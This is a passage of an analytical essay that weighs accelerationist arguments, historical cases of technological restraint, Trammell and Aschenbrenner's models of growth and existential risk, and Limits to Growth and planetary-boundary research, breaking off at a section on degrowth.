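Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Dozens of countries ban the cloning of human babies, and thirty years after Dolly nobody has produced a confirmed case. So restraint can last for decades even when the science is within reach. But few people want a cloned child, the procedure would be dangerous, and a country gains no power over its rivals by allowing it. Restraint also failed with human gene editing in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

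**Supersonic airliners.** The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, when its operators retired it without a successor. An advanced technology can disappear from use while the knowledge survives. But supersonic airliners failed mainly because of noise, fuel costs and too few passengers, so they are weak evidence that people can give up something they badly want. Air forces, which faced rivals, kept their supersonic aircraft.

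**Nuclear power.** Nuclear plants supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and about 9% by 2024. High building costs, accidents and public opposition contributed to the decline, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. This is a more serious test because electricity is valuable to everyone. Opponents and regulators slowed a useful technology for decades in several rich democracies, but France kept its reactors and China built many more. Restraint can also do harm, since countries that avoided nuclear power often burned more coal and gas. Andreessen complains that the United States never built the 1,000 plants that he says President Nixon called for in 1973, and blames "bad ideas" that "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. If he is right, bad ideas can hold back a useful technology for fifty years, so its development was not inevitable.

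**Biological weapons.** Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty that bans these weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed the cheating. This case supports the second step of the argument but counts against the third, because the Soviet Union gained little from its lead in biological weapons and the United States was no weaker for having stopped.

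Nuclear weapons fall between these cases. Pethokoukis quotes the physicist James Chadwick, who realised in 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible" but "inevitable". He was right about the first bomb. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and more than sixty years later only nine do. In *d/acc* (2025), a sequel to his first essay, Buterin counts this as a success for restraint so far. He still thinks restraint is unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will get ahead, and that it "cannot work forever".

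The general claim that nobody can delay a useful technology is therefore false. Delay has worked best where the technology brought little advantage over rivals, where violations were easy to see, or where production needed rare materials and large plants. AI could bring great commercial and military advantages, and software is easy to copy, so cloning is a poor guide to AI. But training the most advanced systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make, and in that respect AI is more like enriched uranium. The historical cases suggest that governments could slow the most expensive AI projects for a time, but they give little reason to think that anyone could stop AI permanently.

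### The will of the universe

Verdon and Bayeslord give the most unusual argument, which derives a duty to accelerate from physics:

1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more useful energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly energy spread out so that it can no longer do work.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective at this.
3. People should help along what the universe favours.
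4. People should therefore accelerate the growth of civilisation.

The first premise relies on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the idea as e/acc uses it: a simple principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, including "super-organisms" such as countries and markets. England's theory starts from a result about how likely a process is compared with its exact reverse. In simplified form, if a process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then

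P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q/kT)

where k is a constant of nature. A process that releases a lot of heat is therefore very hard to undo. If Q is 10 times kT, the process is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards.

The formula gives only a ratio, though, which is not enough to predict which of two processes will happen. Suppose one process releases 10 kT and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of running backwards. Its chance of running forwards is only about 1 in 45 million. Another releases 5 kT but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of running backwards, and so about a 1.5% chance of running forwards. The second process is far more likely even though it releases half as much heat. England's work suggests that matter driven by an outside source of energy can, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy. This falls far short of a law that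 favours stock markets or artificial minds. Thermodynamics is also little help in predicting how quickly anything happens, which is what accelerationists want to change.

Even if the first two premises were true, the third would not follow. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that statements about what is do not by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. A reader of the *Notes* illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe "wills" that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may have the chemistry right, but it gives him no reason to let her die. FAI also rejects this step, though it is sympathetic to much of e/acc. AI systems could rearrange the whole solar system into one intricate crystal, a remarkable physical achievement that would benefit nobody.

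A defender could give up the third premise and argue instead that intelligence and conscious experience are valuable, so more of them would be better. That is a respectable moral view, but the physics no longer supports it, and much would depend on whether AI systems were conscious. Verdon and Bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence (intelligence without experience) because evolution would put it at a disadvantage. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, identifies this as a central point of disagreement. The *Notes* give no evidence for the disadvantage. If unconscious systems were just as good at acquiring resources, acceleration could fill the galaxy with machines and leave no conscious beings.

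### Central control as the greater danger

A fifth argument has the widest appeal, including among people who fear AI. Its proponents claim that slowing a dangerous technology requires an authority that can watch everyone and stop them. They think this authority would be more dangerous than the technology, because it would make serious mistakes, might turn tyrannical, and would be hard to remove.

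Accelerationists give different reasons for distrusting the authority. Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Verdon and Bayeslord add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads through all of it. They propose variety as the remedy, citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Buterin is more worried that AI could remove an old limit on tyranny, rulers' inability to pay attention to everything. He reasons that if OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500 might control a whole country.

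Hayek's argument is strong against a government that tries to set every price, but a rule against selling a particular pathogen requires much less knowledge. The argument from variety relies on competition, which improves a population because some members fail and others survive. When one firm collapses, its rivals can learn from the mistake, but there is no other civilisation to carry on if humanity suffers an existential catastrophe.

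Buterin's fear of tyranny also does not support general acceleration, because surveillance tools would advance along with everything else. He raises this objection to e/acc himself, arguing that where attack is easier than defence, decentralised acceleration leaves a constant risk either of disaster or of somebody who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. Good defences would reduce both dangers, since people who can stop a virus with clean air and quick vaccines have less need for compulsory lockdowns.

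The defences that d/acc relies on may not arrive in time, or at all. Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling, that advanced AI might be only a few years away, too soon to build all these protections. In response, he first proposed legal liability for the users, sellers and developers of AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips could, for example, stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. This would be a narrow form of central control that leaves consumer computers alone. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from most safety rules. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the longer-term concern that the programme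 depends on inventors who choose to build only protective things, and that incentives may erode this culture long after its founders are dead.

The case against central control is best taken as a constraint on how to slow or steer technology. It is a strong objection to a world government with cameras in every home, but a much weaker one to liability law or limits on a few large computing centres.

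### Whether accelerationists see a risky transition

Andreessen rejects the idea that civilisation is going through a risky transition. He lists "existential risk" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation. The danger he fears is stagnation, which he thinks leads to conflict and collapse. Williams and Srnicek accept that civilisation is in danger, mainly from climate breakdown, and want political control of technology to address that danger. Buterin accepts the idea of a risky transition most fully. He pictures humanity with dangers behind it and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, so the choice of path matters as much as the speed.

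Land considers human survival irrelevant. FAI quotes his prediction that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and likens e/accs to AI doomers because both expect an intelligence explosion that humanity might not survive. The *Notes* treat the replacement of biological humans as progress, by analogy with earlier species that gave rise to new ones. Someone who regards machines as humanity's rightful heirs would not call human extinction a catastrophe, so part of the disagreement over AI risk is about values and would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

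Pethokoukis accepts the danger and concludes that people should hurry. He applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed to AI: if safe development takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty shortens the time spent in danger. This argument holds for state risk but not for step risk. He also reports that the economist Chad Jones reaches a more cautious conclusion about how much risk AI's economic benefits can justify.

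### The movement and its allies in 2026

Accelerationism had reached the centre of American power by the mid-2020s. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House and Land as an almost mythic figure in Silicon Valley. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025. Later that year, Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI.

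These alliances rest on financial interests as well as philosophy. Wikipedia's article on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that a proposed minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to switch his support to Trump. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Verdon runs Extropic, a company that designs computer chips for AI. Both men stand to profit from the policies they recommend, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

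The movement remains divided. In April 2026 a16z posted a debate between Buterin and Verdon, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and who will benefit from it. According to the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon favours moving as fast as possible, while Buterin favours accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and a loss of control. Another of the firm's podcast episodes argues against an AI pause, while Buterin has already described the kind of temporary pause he would accept.

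## Whether faster development lowers total risk

Pethokoukis's advice to hurry through the dangerous period comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who make the most careful case that speed can improve humanity's chances. They concluded in 2024 that even people who care only about survival "should often cheer technological advances despite their short-term hazards". They say "often" because the result depends on where the danger comes from and how well governments respond to it.

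### Spending less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, so the risk at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time civilisation spends there. If Ȧ is the amount by which A rises each year, cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Doubling the speed at every level therefore halves X. Suppose that civilisation has three stages ahead of it and is safe afterwards. At the present pace, each stage lasts 50 years, and the annual hazard is 0.1% in the first, 0.3% in the second and 0.1% in the third.

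| Pace | Cumulative risk X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.5 | 61% |
| Present speed | 0.25 | 78% |
| Double the present speed | 0.125 | 88% |
| Permanent stop in the first stage | Infinite | 0 |

The permanent stop looks safest for a long time, since a hazard of 0.1% a year takes 250 years to add up to 0.25, but the risk keeps accumulating after that. Doubling the speed halves the time civilisation spends in the second stage, which it would have had to go through anyway, though it looks worse at first because the hazard triples after 25 years instead of 50.

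A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that this reasoning fails if the peak of danger is high enough. But if civilisation has to cross the peak, a higher one makes it more important to cross quickly. The worry makes more sense as a reason not to cross at all. A society that stopped where the hazard was 1 in 10,000 a year would eventually suffer a catastrophe, but it could expect to last another 10,000 years first, and its members might prefer that to a crossing with a 90% chance of catastrophe.

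The acceleration also has to last. If a boom lifts technology for ten years and a slump returns it to its old schedule, people face the hazards of a later stage without reaching safety any sooner. While the hazard is rising with technology, such a boom increases total risk. Going back to a safer level does not help either if development then resumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again.

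When X is infinite, a temporary acceleration does not improve the chance of survival, because removing a finite amount of risk still leaves an infinite amount. A permanent acceleration can make survival possible by making X finite. For example, if the hazard is proportional to 1/A, it falls too slowly for X to be finite when A rises in proportion to time, but X is finite when A rises with the square of time.

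None of this is a reason to expect a safe stage. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up based on this argument alone would be what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "blind hope".

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, they add a planner who makes choices for society as a whole. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A. The planner lets them consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky methods of production or paying for pandemic detection. Actual consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

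δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume α is positive, granting pessimists that new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. They also assume β is larger than α. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while people keep their old level of consumption, x falls by half. The better technology multiplies the hazard by two and the sacrifice divides it by four, so the hazard halves. If β were no larger than α, even spending all the proceeds of growth on safety would not reduce the hazard, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero.

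Whether society wants to give up consumption for this safety depends on γ (gamma), the curvature of the utility function, which describes how much well-being people get from consumption. An extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone with consumption C. With γ = 1.5, someone whose consumption quadruples values an extra dollar one-eighth as much. They also have a better life to lose, and both changes make them more willing to make that trade.

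The planner keeps buying safety until a little more consumption is worth exactly as much as the survival chances it would cost. If V is the value of civilisation's future, with later years discounted, this balance gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV)

| γ | Value of the future, V | Hazard rate | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Grows as fast as C^(1−γ) | Settles at a constant level | Impossible |
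| Exactly 1 | Grows in proportion to time | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Impossible |
| Above 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially | Possible |

If γ is above 1, the well-being people can get from consumption is limited. Each further gain in consumption is worth less, but people would still lose everything in a catastrophe. With γ = 1.5 and V near its ceiling, every fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays valuable enough that society never stops taking risks for it.

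Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, where values above 1 are common. Economists infer such values from how people save, work and invest at present incomes, but nobody has seen how people choose when they are a hundred times richer. If new inventions such as treatments for ageing kept extra spending valuable, people's desire for safety might grow more slowly than the model implies.

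In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe follows an "existential risk Kuznets curve", rising until society is rich enough to start making sacrifices for safety. Their simulation starts around 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes that technology grows by 2% a year. The simulated risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2050. They chose the parameters partly to make the graph clear, so the 2050 date is not a forecast. In the simulation, civilisation has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself from today onwards.

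With these parameters the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption keeps growing by 0.8% a year, but the fraction x shrinks by 1.2% a year towards zero. People in the distant future would be much richer than we are and would still give up nearly everything they could consume for safety. This is very different from Andreessen's programme. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth lowers risk in their model largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

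The curve does not depend on this particular formula for the hazard. It also appears in a version where each product can have several independent safeguards and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Safety takes fewer resources in that version, and the hazard falls by 1% a year. With some other formulas, the planner lets technology advance but holds consumption at a fixed level forever, so faster technological development is compatible with an end to consumption growth.

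### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what would happen if technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead. At 2% annual growth, this means raising A by about 22%. Civilisation would skip the risk it would otherwise have faced over those ten years, when the hazard would have started at 0.1% a year and risen by 2% annually. The change in cumulative risk is

−0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ exp(0.02t) dt ≈ −0.011

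The chance of survival is exp(−X), so a fall of 0.011 in X raises it by about 1.1%, from about 65% to 65.7%.

A gain of 0.7 points matters a great deal when the threat is to everyone who might ever live. But a leap that carried more than about a 1.1% chance of existential catastrophe would leave civilisation worse off. Ord puts the danger from AI at 1 in 10 over a century, so haste would cancel the benefit if it raised that danger by only about a ninth. Safety measures could achieve the same gain without any leap by halving the hazard for the next 18 years.

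In the model, a more gradual acceleration also leads people to buy more safety now, because they expect to be much richer soon and so have more to protect.

Greater concern for the future also lowers the hazard, and with these parameters it does so more than growth does. Once the society is very rich, a permanent 10% increase in technology lowers the hazard by about 2%. Dividing the planner's discount rate by 1.1, from 2% to about 1.8%, lowers it by about 7%. Growth would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

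Slow growth can be fatal in this model even if it never stops. Suppose technology grows in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially. With the simulation's parameters, that power has to be greater than 5 for civilisation to have any chance of lasting. Otherwise, society gets richer too slowly to bring the hazard down in time.

### When new technologies are the danger

The case for speed is weaker if the danger comes from developing technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this step risk by making the hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). Faster development then raises the hazard each year but leaves fewer years at each level. The risk at each level is proportional to

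Ȧ^ζ / Ȧ = Ȧ^(ζ−1)

| ζ | Total step risk at double speed | Total step risk at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as high | 1.41 times as high |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 | Twice as high | Half as high |

These figures assume that policy stays the same. Running several risky experiments at once is safer than running them one after another if ζ is below 1, and more dangerous if ζ is above 1, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next.

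In the "Russian roulette" model in Chad Jones's 2016 paper *Life and Growth*, total risk depends on how many discoveries people make, not on how quickly they make them. Each discovery makes people richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. Suppose 30 discoveries lie ahead and each has a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all of them is 74%, whether they take 30 years or 300. If people stop for good after ten, the chance is 90%.

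A complete stop can be the safest choice even when a slowdown achieves nothing, because a slowdown only postpones later discoveries, while a stop prevents them. With ζ below 1, a slowdown increases total risk, but a stop would still remove all further step risk. A stop has this advantage only if existing technologies carry no state risk.

Jones finds that with γ above 1, society should grow to a certain level and then stop, since by then another small gain in consumption is not worth the gamble. If a 1% improvement in technology carries a risk of π × 1%, the best place to stop is

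A = [(π + γ − 1)/π]^(1/(γ−1))

Suppose that today's hazard of 0.1% a year comes entirely from 2% annual growth, which makes π equal to 0.05. With γ = 1.5, the stopping point is 121 times the level of consumption at which life is barely worth living. Present consumption in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is about 9 times that level, so the economy would grow roughly thirteenfold before stopping. The discount rate doesn't affect the stopping point, because both the gain in consumption and the possible loss of civilisation would be permanent.

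Without a safety policy, stopping is best only if ζ is exactly 1. If ζ is higher, people can make the risk of each discovery as small as they like by going slowly enough, so it is always worth making a little more progress. If ζ is lower, they can do the same by going fast enough, so the best plan is to advance as quickly as possible. The last case is hard to believe about AI, because a company that built ten generations of AI systems in one afternoon could not test any of them before building the next. Even if ζ is below 1 at moderate speeds, it can hardly stay below 1 at very high speeds.

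Safety policy strengthens the case for acceleration. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers step risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a threshold of 5 with the simulation's parameters. Faster development leads the planner to spend more on safety, and one measure can protect against several dangers at once. For example, monitoring waste water for new viruses costs the same however many laboratories might release one.

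Other protections, such as the safety equipment in each laboratory, have to be paid for again with every project. AI probably involves both kinds of cost, since developers can reuse a good safety method but have to test each new system separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula exaggerates the savings from sharing, and they do not claim to have studied step risk thoroughly. The more generous threshold also applies only after the planner starts making sacrifices. In the basic simulation this happens about 25 years from now, so the threshold today would still be 1.

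### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the paper in December 2025. In the new abstract, they put less emphasis on acceleration itself and consider which rate of growth minimises total risk, which they say is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, beyond which they have to choose between the two.

The change matters most when step risk grows more than proportionally with speed. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the revision, the safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A simple example shows why. Let s be the speed of development, with today's speed equal to 1, and let ζ be 2. If state risk contributes 0.04 to cumulative risk at today's speed and step risk contributes 0.01,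 the total is

X = 0.04/s + 0.01s

At today's speed, the total risk X is 0.05, of which state risk contributes 0.04 and step risk 0.01. Doubling the speed cuts X to its minimum of 0.04, but quadrupling it brings X back to 0.05. If state risk instead contributes 0.01 and step risk 0.04, the minimum is still 0.04 but occurs at half today's speed.

If the safest speed of development is above zero, that is an argument against a permanent stop, but not against slowing down. 2PM goes too far in concluding that risk "is outrun". Someone who believes, like Ord, that most of the danger this century comes from building AI could accept every equation and still want development to be slower than it is now.

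### Where the argument fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which safety improves with time rather than with technology. Let the hazard be A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If development speeds up so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

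Some real protections take time to develop, however fast technology advances. Governments take years to negotiate treaties, regulators need time to gain experience, and some effects of a new system appear only after people have used it for a while. Other protections improve with technology, as when better computers help researchers find flaws in software. If AI speeds up invention much more than it speeds up the work of parliaments and courts, the counterexample becomes more realistic.

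The result can also fail if policy is bad. The planner in the model knows the risks and acts for everyone, but governments and companies have rivals. In a 2019 discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objects that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Wealth would make such a country more eager to survive, but also better able to pay for an arms race.

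*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work. When the market is large enough, firms in the model race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can improve the outcome in some versions of the model. A single planner choosing for everyone does not have to race. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that such a planner would spend heavily on AI safety and in some cases would not build transformative AI at all.

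Some evidence suggests that actual policy is far from the planner's. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this is about 0.06% of world consumption for a one-twentieth reduction in the risk. The estimate implies a β of at least 87, compared with 2 in their simulation. If it is even roughly right, safety is extremely cheap. That makes survival easier to achieve, but it also means that governments are neglecting safety spending the planner would have made long ago.

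Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that faster growth can lower total risk even if policy is imperfect today, as long as society eventually weighs safety against consumption sensibly, because growth brings that day closer. They argue that slower development would reduce total risk only if policy failed severely and for a long time. This is a fair response to the objection that legislatures act slowly, but it is less convincing for a race to build AI, in which a few years of bad policy might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

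The result also requires every technology to speed up together, so it fails if only dangerous fields do. Much of what people call accelerating AI is selective, because companies can add computing power to AI training much faster than anyone can expand the institutions that check the results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves favour measures against specific risks, as long as these do not slow technology in general too much.

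### Thorstad's criticism and the reply

In the first draft, which he wrote alone in 2019, Aschenbrenner claimed that even a short period of stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future. He also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research brought rapidly diminishing returns. According to *Summary* (Harris, 2023), Thorstad objected to the 2020 version, arguing that technology drives the worst dangers more than consumption does, that safety work may not be enough, and that actual policy may be worse than the best available.

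*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, which proposes extensions to the 2020 model, makes a point in favour of the older approach: ideas in academic papers do no direct damage until somebody uses them. A civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. But this argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, which need large plants, than for a pathogen that a small group could make from published instructions.

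The 2024 paper addresses the consumption objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. With x fixed, new technology raises the risk, as Thorstad says. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model is robust to his criticism, and on this point they are right.

A version of his doubt about safety work remains, which is whether β is really larger than α. Shulman and Thornley's estimate suggests that β is larger at present, but the estimate covers a small amount of spending over one decade. The first precautions may be cheap and the last ones impossible at any price. If no amount of money could control a superintelligent AI, wealth would not reduce that risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the gap between the best policy and the actual one could weaken or reverse their result, and they call for more research on it.

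### Clancy on a year without science

The economist Matt Clancy used forecasts instead of a general theory. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he considers what the world would gain or lose by pausing science for a year. A pause would delay improvements in income and health, but also discoveries that could help people engineer pandemics. He took his estimates of that danger from a large forecasting tournament that included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

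Clancy finds that the returns to science are strongly positive, even after subtracting the expected harm from engineered pandemics, if he leaves aside the possibility that civilisation ends. When he includes that possibility, whether the returns are positive depends on whose forecasts he uses and how much weight he gives to the long-run future. The median expert put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at about 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.01%.

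Whether the pause would lower total risk also depends on how the danger ends. If dangerous knowledge stays dangerous forever, discovering it a year later gives humanity one more year of safety. If later research would provide a reliable defence, the pause delays that defence by a year too, and the dangerous period lasts as long as it would have without the pause.

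## Stopping growth or making it sustainable

Clancy's pause would interrupt science for a year. Most critics of growth worry instead about how much people dig up, burn and throw away. The table separates four aims that both sides often confuse.

| Aim | What would stop or shrink | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halting technology | New inventions | Production with today's methods, even more of it |
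| Halting growth in output | The rise in the total value of goods and services | New inventions and a changing mix of products |
| Shrinking resource use | The tonnes of material and units of energy that people use | Inventions, and output that needs less of both |
| Growing within ecological limits | Environmental damage | Inventions and growth in output |

A country could stop growing without stopping technological change, for example by holding its output constant while replacing coal with solar power. It could also ban inventions and keep growing by building more coal plants. Supporters of degrowth mainly want to reduce resource use and accept that output will probably fall as a result, while "green growth" means growing within ecological limits.

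### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 1972) describes how a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the world economy up to the year 2100. Their model, World3, links population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, *Recalibration of limits to growth*, 2023). More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories make the equipment for still more factories. Hunger, pollution and worn-out machinery slow this growth, but often after a delay, so population and industry can overshoot the level that the planet can support.

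In the standard run, with no new policies, miners use up the best deposits first. Extracting each further tonne then takes more machinery, which leaves less capital for factories, farms and hospitals. Industrial output falls, followed by food production and population. Meadows and her colleagues tested whether various changes would prevent these declines.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
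| Twice the resources | Growth lasts longer, then pollution causes a collapse |
| Constant population from 1975 | Incomes rise quickly, then industry collapses as resources run out |
| Constant population from 1975 and constant capital from 1985 | A stable period, then decline as resources run short |
| Constant population and capital, with three-quarters less resource use and pollution per unit of output, better soil care and longer-lasting equipment | Lasting stability, at three times the average world income of the time |
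| A more gradual version of the same policies, begun in 1975 | Stability, with more people and lower living standards |
| The gradual version, begun in 2000 | Food and resource shortages before 2100 |

The model runs were stable only with both better technology and an end to growth. Meadows and colleagues wanted to hold population and capital constant, which they called "equilibrium", but did not want to halt invention. They expected a collapse to take different forms in different regions, and perhaps to happen gradually.

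### Fifty years of comparisons

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the Limits to Growth model with data on ten variables. Herrington counted how often each scenario was among the closest fits, allowing ties. The scenario with exceptionally fast technological progress scored seven, the one with doubled resources six, the standard run four and the stabilised world three. Growth stops within about a decade in the two best-fitting scenarios, but of these two, only the doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse.

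This is weak evidence for any of the scenarios. Herrington points out that the two best-fitting ones hardly differ before 2020, so they could not be told apart using data up to 2019. A good fit to decades of growth also does not show that the model is right about the decline that follows. Her food figures count against the model, because in all four scenarios food per person was already falling at the end of the comparison, while the real supply was still rising.

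Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model itself, varying 35 of its parameters to match data from the past 50 years. In the new version, which fits the data about 18% better, resource depletion causes the collapse between 2024 and 2030. However, one of the new parameter values puts 102% of working-age people in the labour force, which is impossible. Nebel and colleagues also warn that the timing is unreliable, because resources and pollution are the hardest variables to compare with data.

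The slump had not arrived by 2025. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, blamed distortions from the Covid years and raised the model's initial resources by about a fifth, which moved the peak to roughly the present. His post is informal and relies mainly on motor vehicle production, and he could not tell which of three resource figures was best. If modellers can add resources each time the slump fails to appear, they cannot use the model to predict when it will come.

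Supporters answer that their argument never depended on the date. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), they stress that most runs end in collapse even when the assumptions change. But all these runs use the same equations, so their agreement is weak evidence that the equations describe the world.

### What economists objected to

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) never claimed that resources would run out by 1990, though many critics attacked it for saying so. Economists such as Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow made the better objection that its model, World3, has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so mining companies look for more, manufacturers switch to aluminium or glass fibre, and scrap dealers recycle. William Nordhaus added that the modellers had too little data to support their equations.

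The economist Julian Simon bet on this reasoning in 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich chose five metals that he expected to become scarcer, and Simon bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by 1990. Simon won, although Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. Fossil fuels also proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed, as Jørgen Randers, a member of the original team, later accepted.

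The objection is much weaker for pollution. A mine's owner charges for copper, but polluters don't pay to use the atmosphere unless a government makes them. Solow expected public pressure for higher taxes on scarce resources, and Herrington replies that such taxes still fall far short of the social costs. Economists therefore have a good answer to the run in which resources give out, but their answer to the run in which pollution causes the collapse depends on what governments do.

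### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues tried to measure pressure on the environment more directly. They named nine processes that keep the Earth in the fairly stable state in which civilisation developed, and proposed a boundary for each. Humanity had crossed seven of the nine by the 2026 assessment, according to Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries*, a website supported by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The number was also seven in 2025. The Human Quest's *The Nine Planetary Boundaries* (2026) lists the seven crossed that year as climate change, damage to living ecosystems, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, ocean acidification, and synthetic substances such as plastics. All seven were getting worse, and only the ozone layer and airborne particles were still within their global limits.

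Crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of large and perhaps irreversible change. Portfolio Adviser's *Earth on ‘red alert’ as it breaches six of nine Planetary Boundaries* noted of the 2024 assessment that this does not mean drastic changes overnight. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, which the atmosphere passed in the late 1980s. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* put the level at 423, close to the 450 at which the risk becomes high. Somewhere above the boundary there may be tipping points, where an ice sheet or a rainforest starts to change in ways people cannot reverse.

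Some of the boundaries have no known tipping point for the planet as a whole. Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger argued in 2012 that this was true of six of them, including fresh water and nitrogen, where most of the damage is regional. For example, farmers who drain a river in Spain do not empty one in Canada. Defenders of the boundaries reply that regional damage adds up through trade and climate, and that if we wait for proof of a global threshold, we could find it too late.

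Humanity has crossed seven of the boundaries, which is a strong reason to expect harm to harvests, coasts and wildlife, and may make wars more likely. The crossings do not show that civilisation will end, because none of the boundaries is an estimate of the hazard rate. Ord knew that humanity had crossed several of them and still put the existential risk from climate change at only about 1 in 1,000 over a century.

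### The case for degrowth

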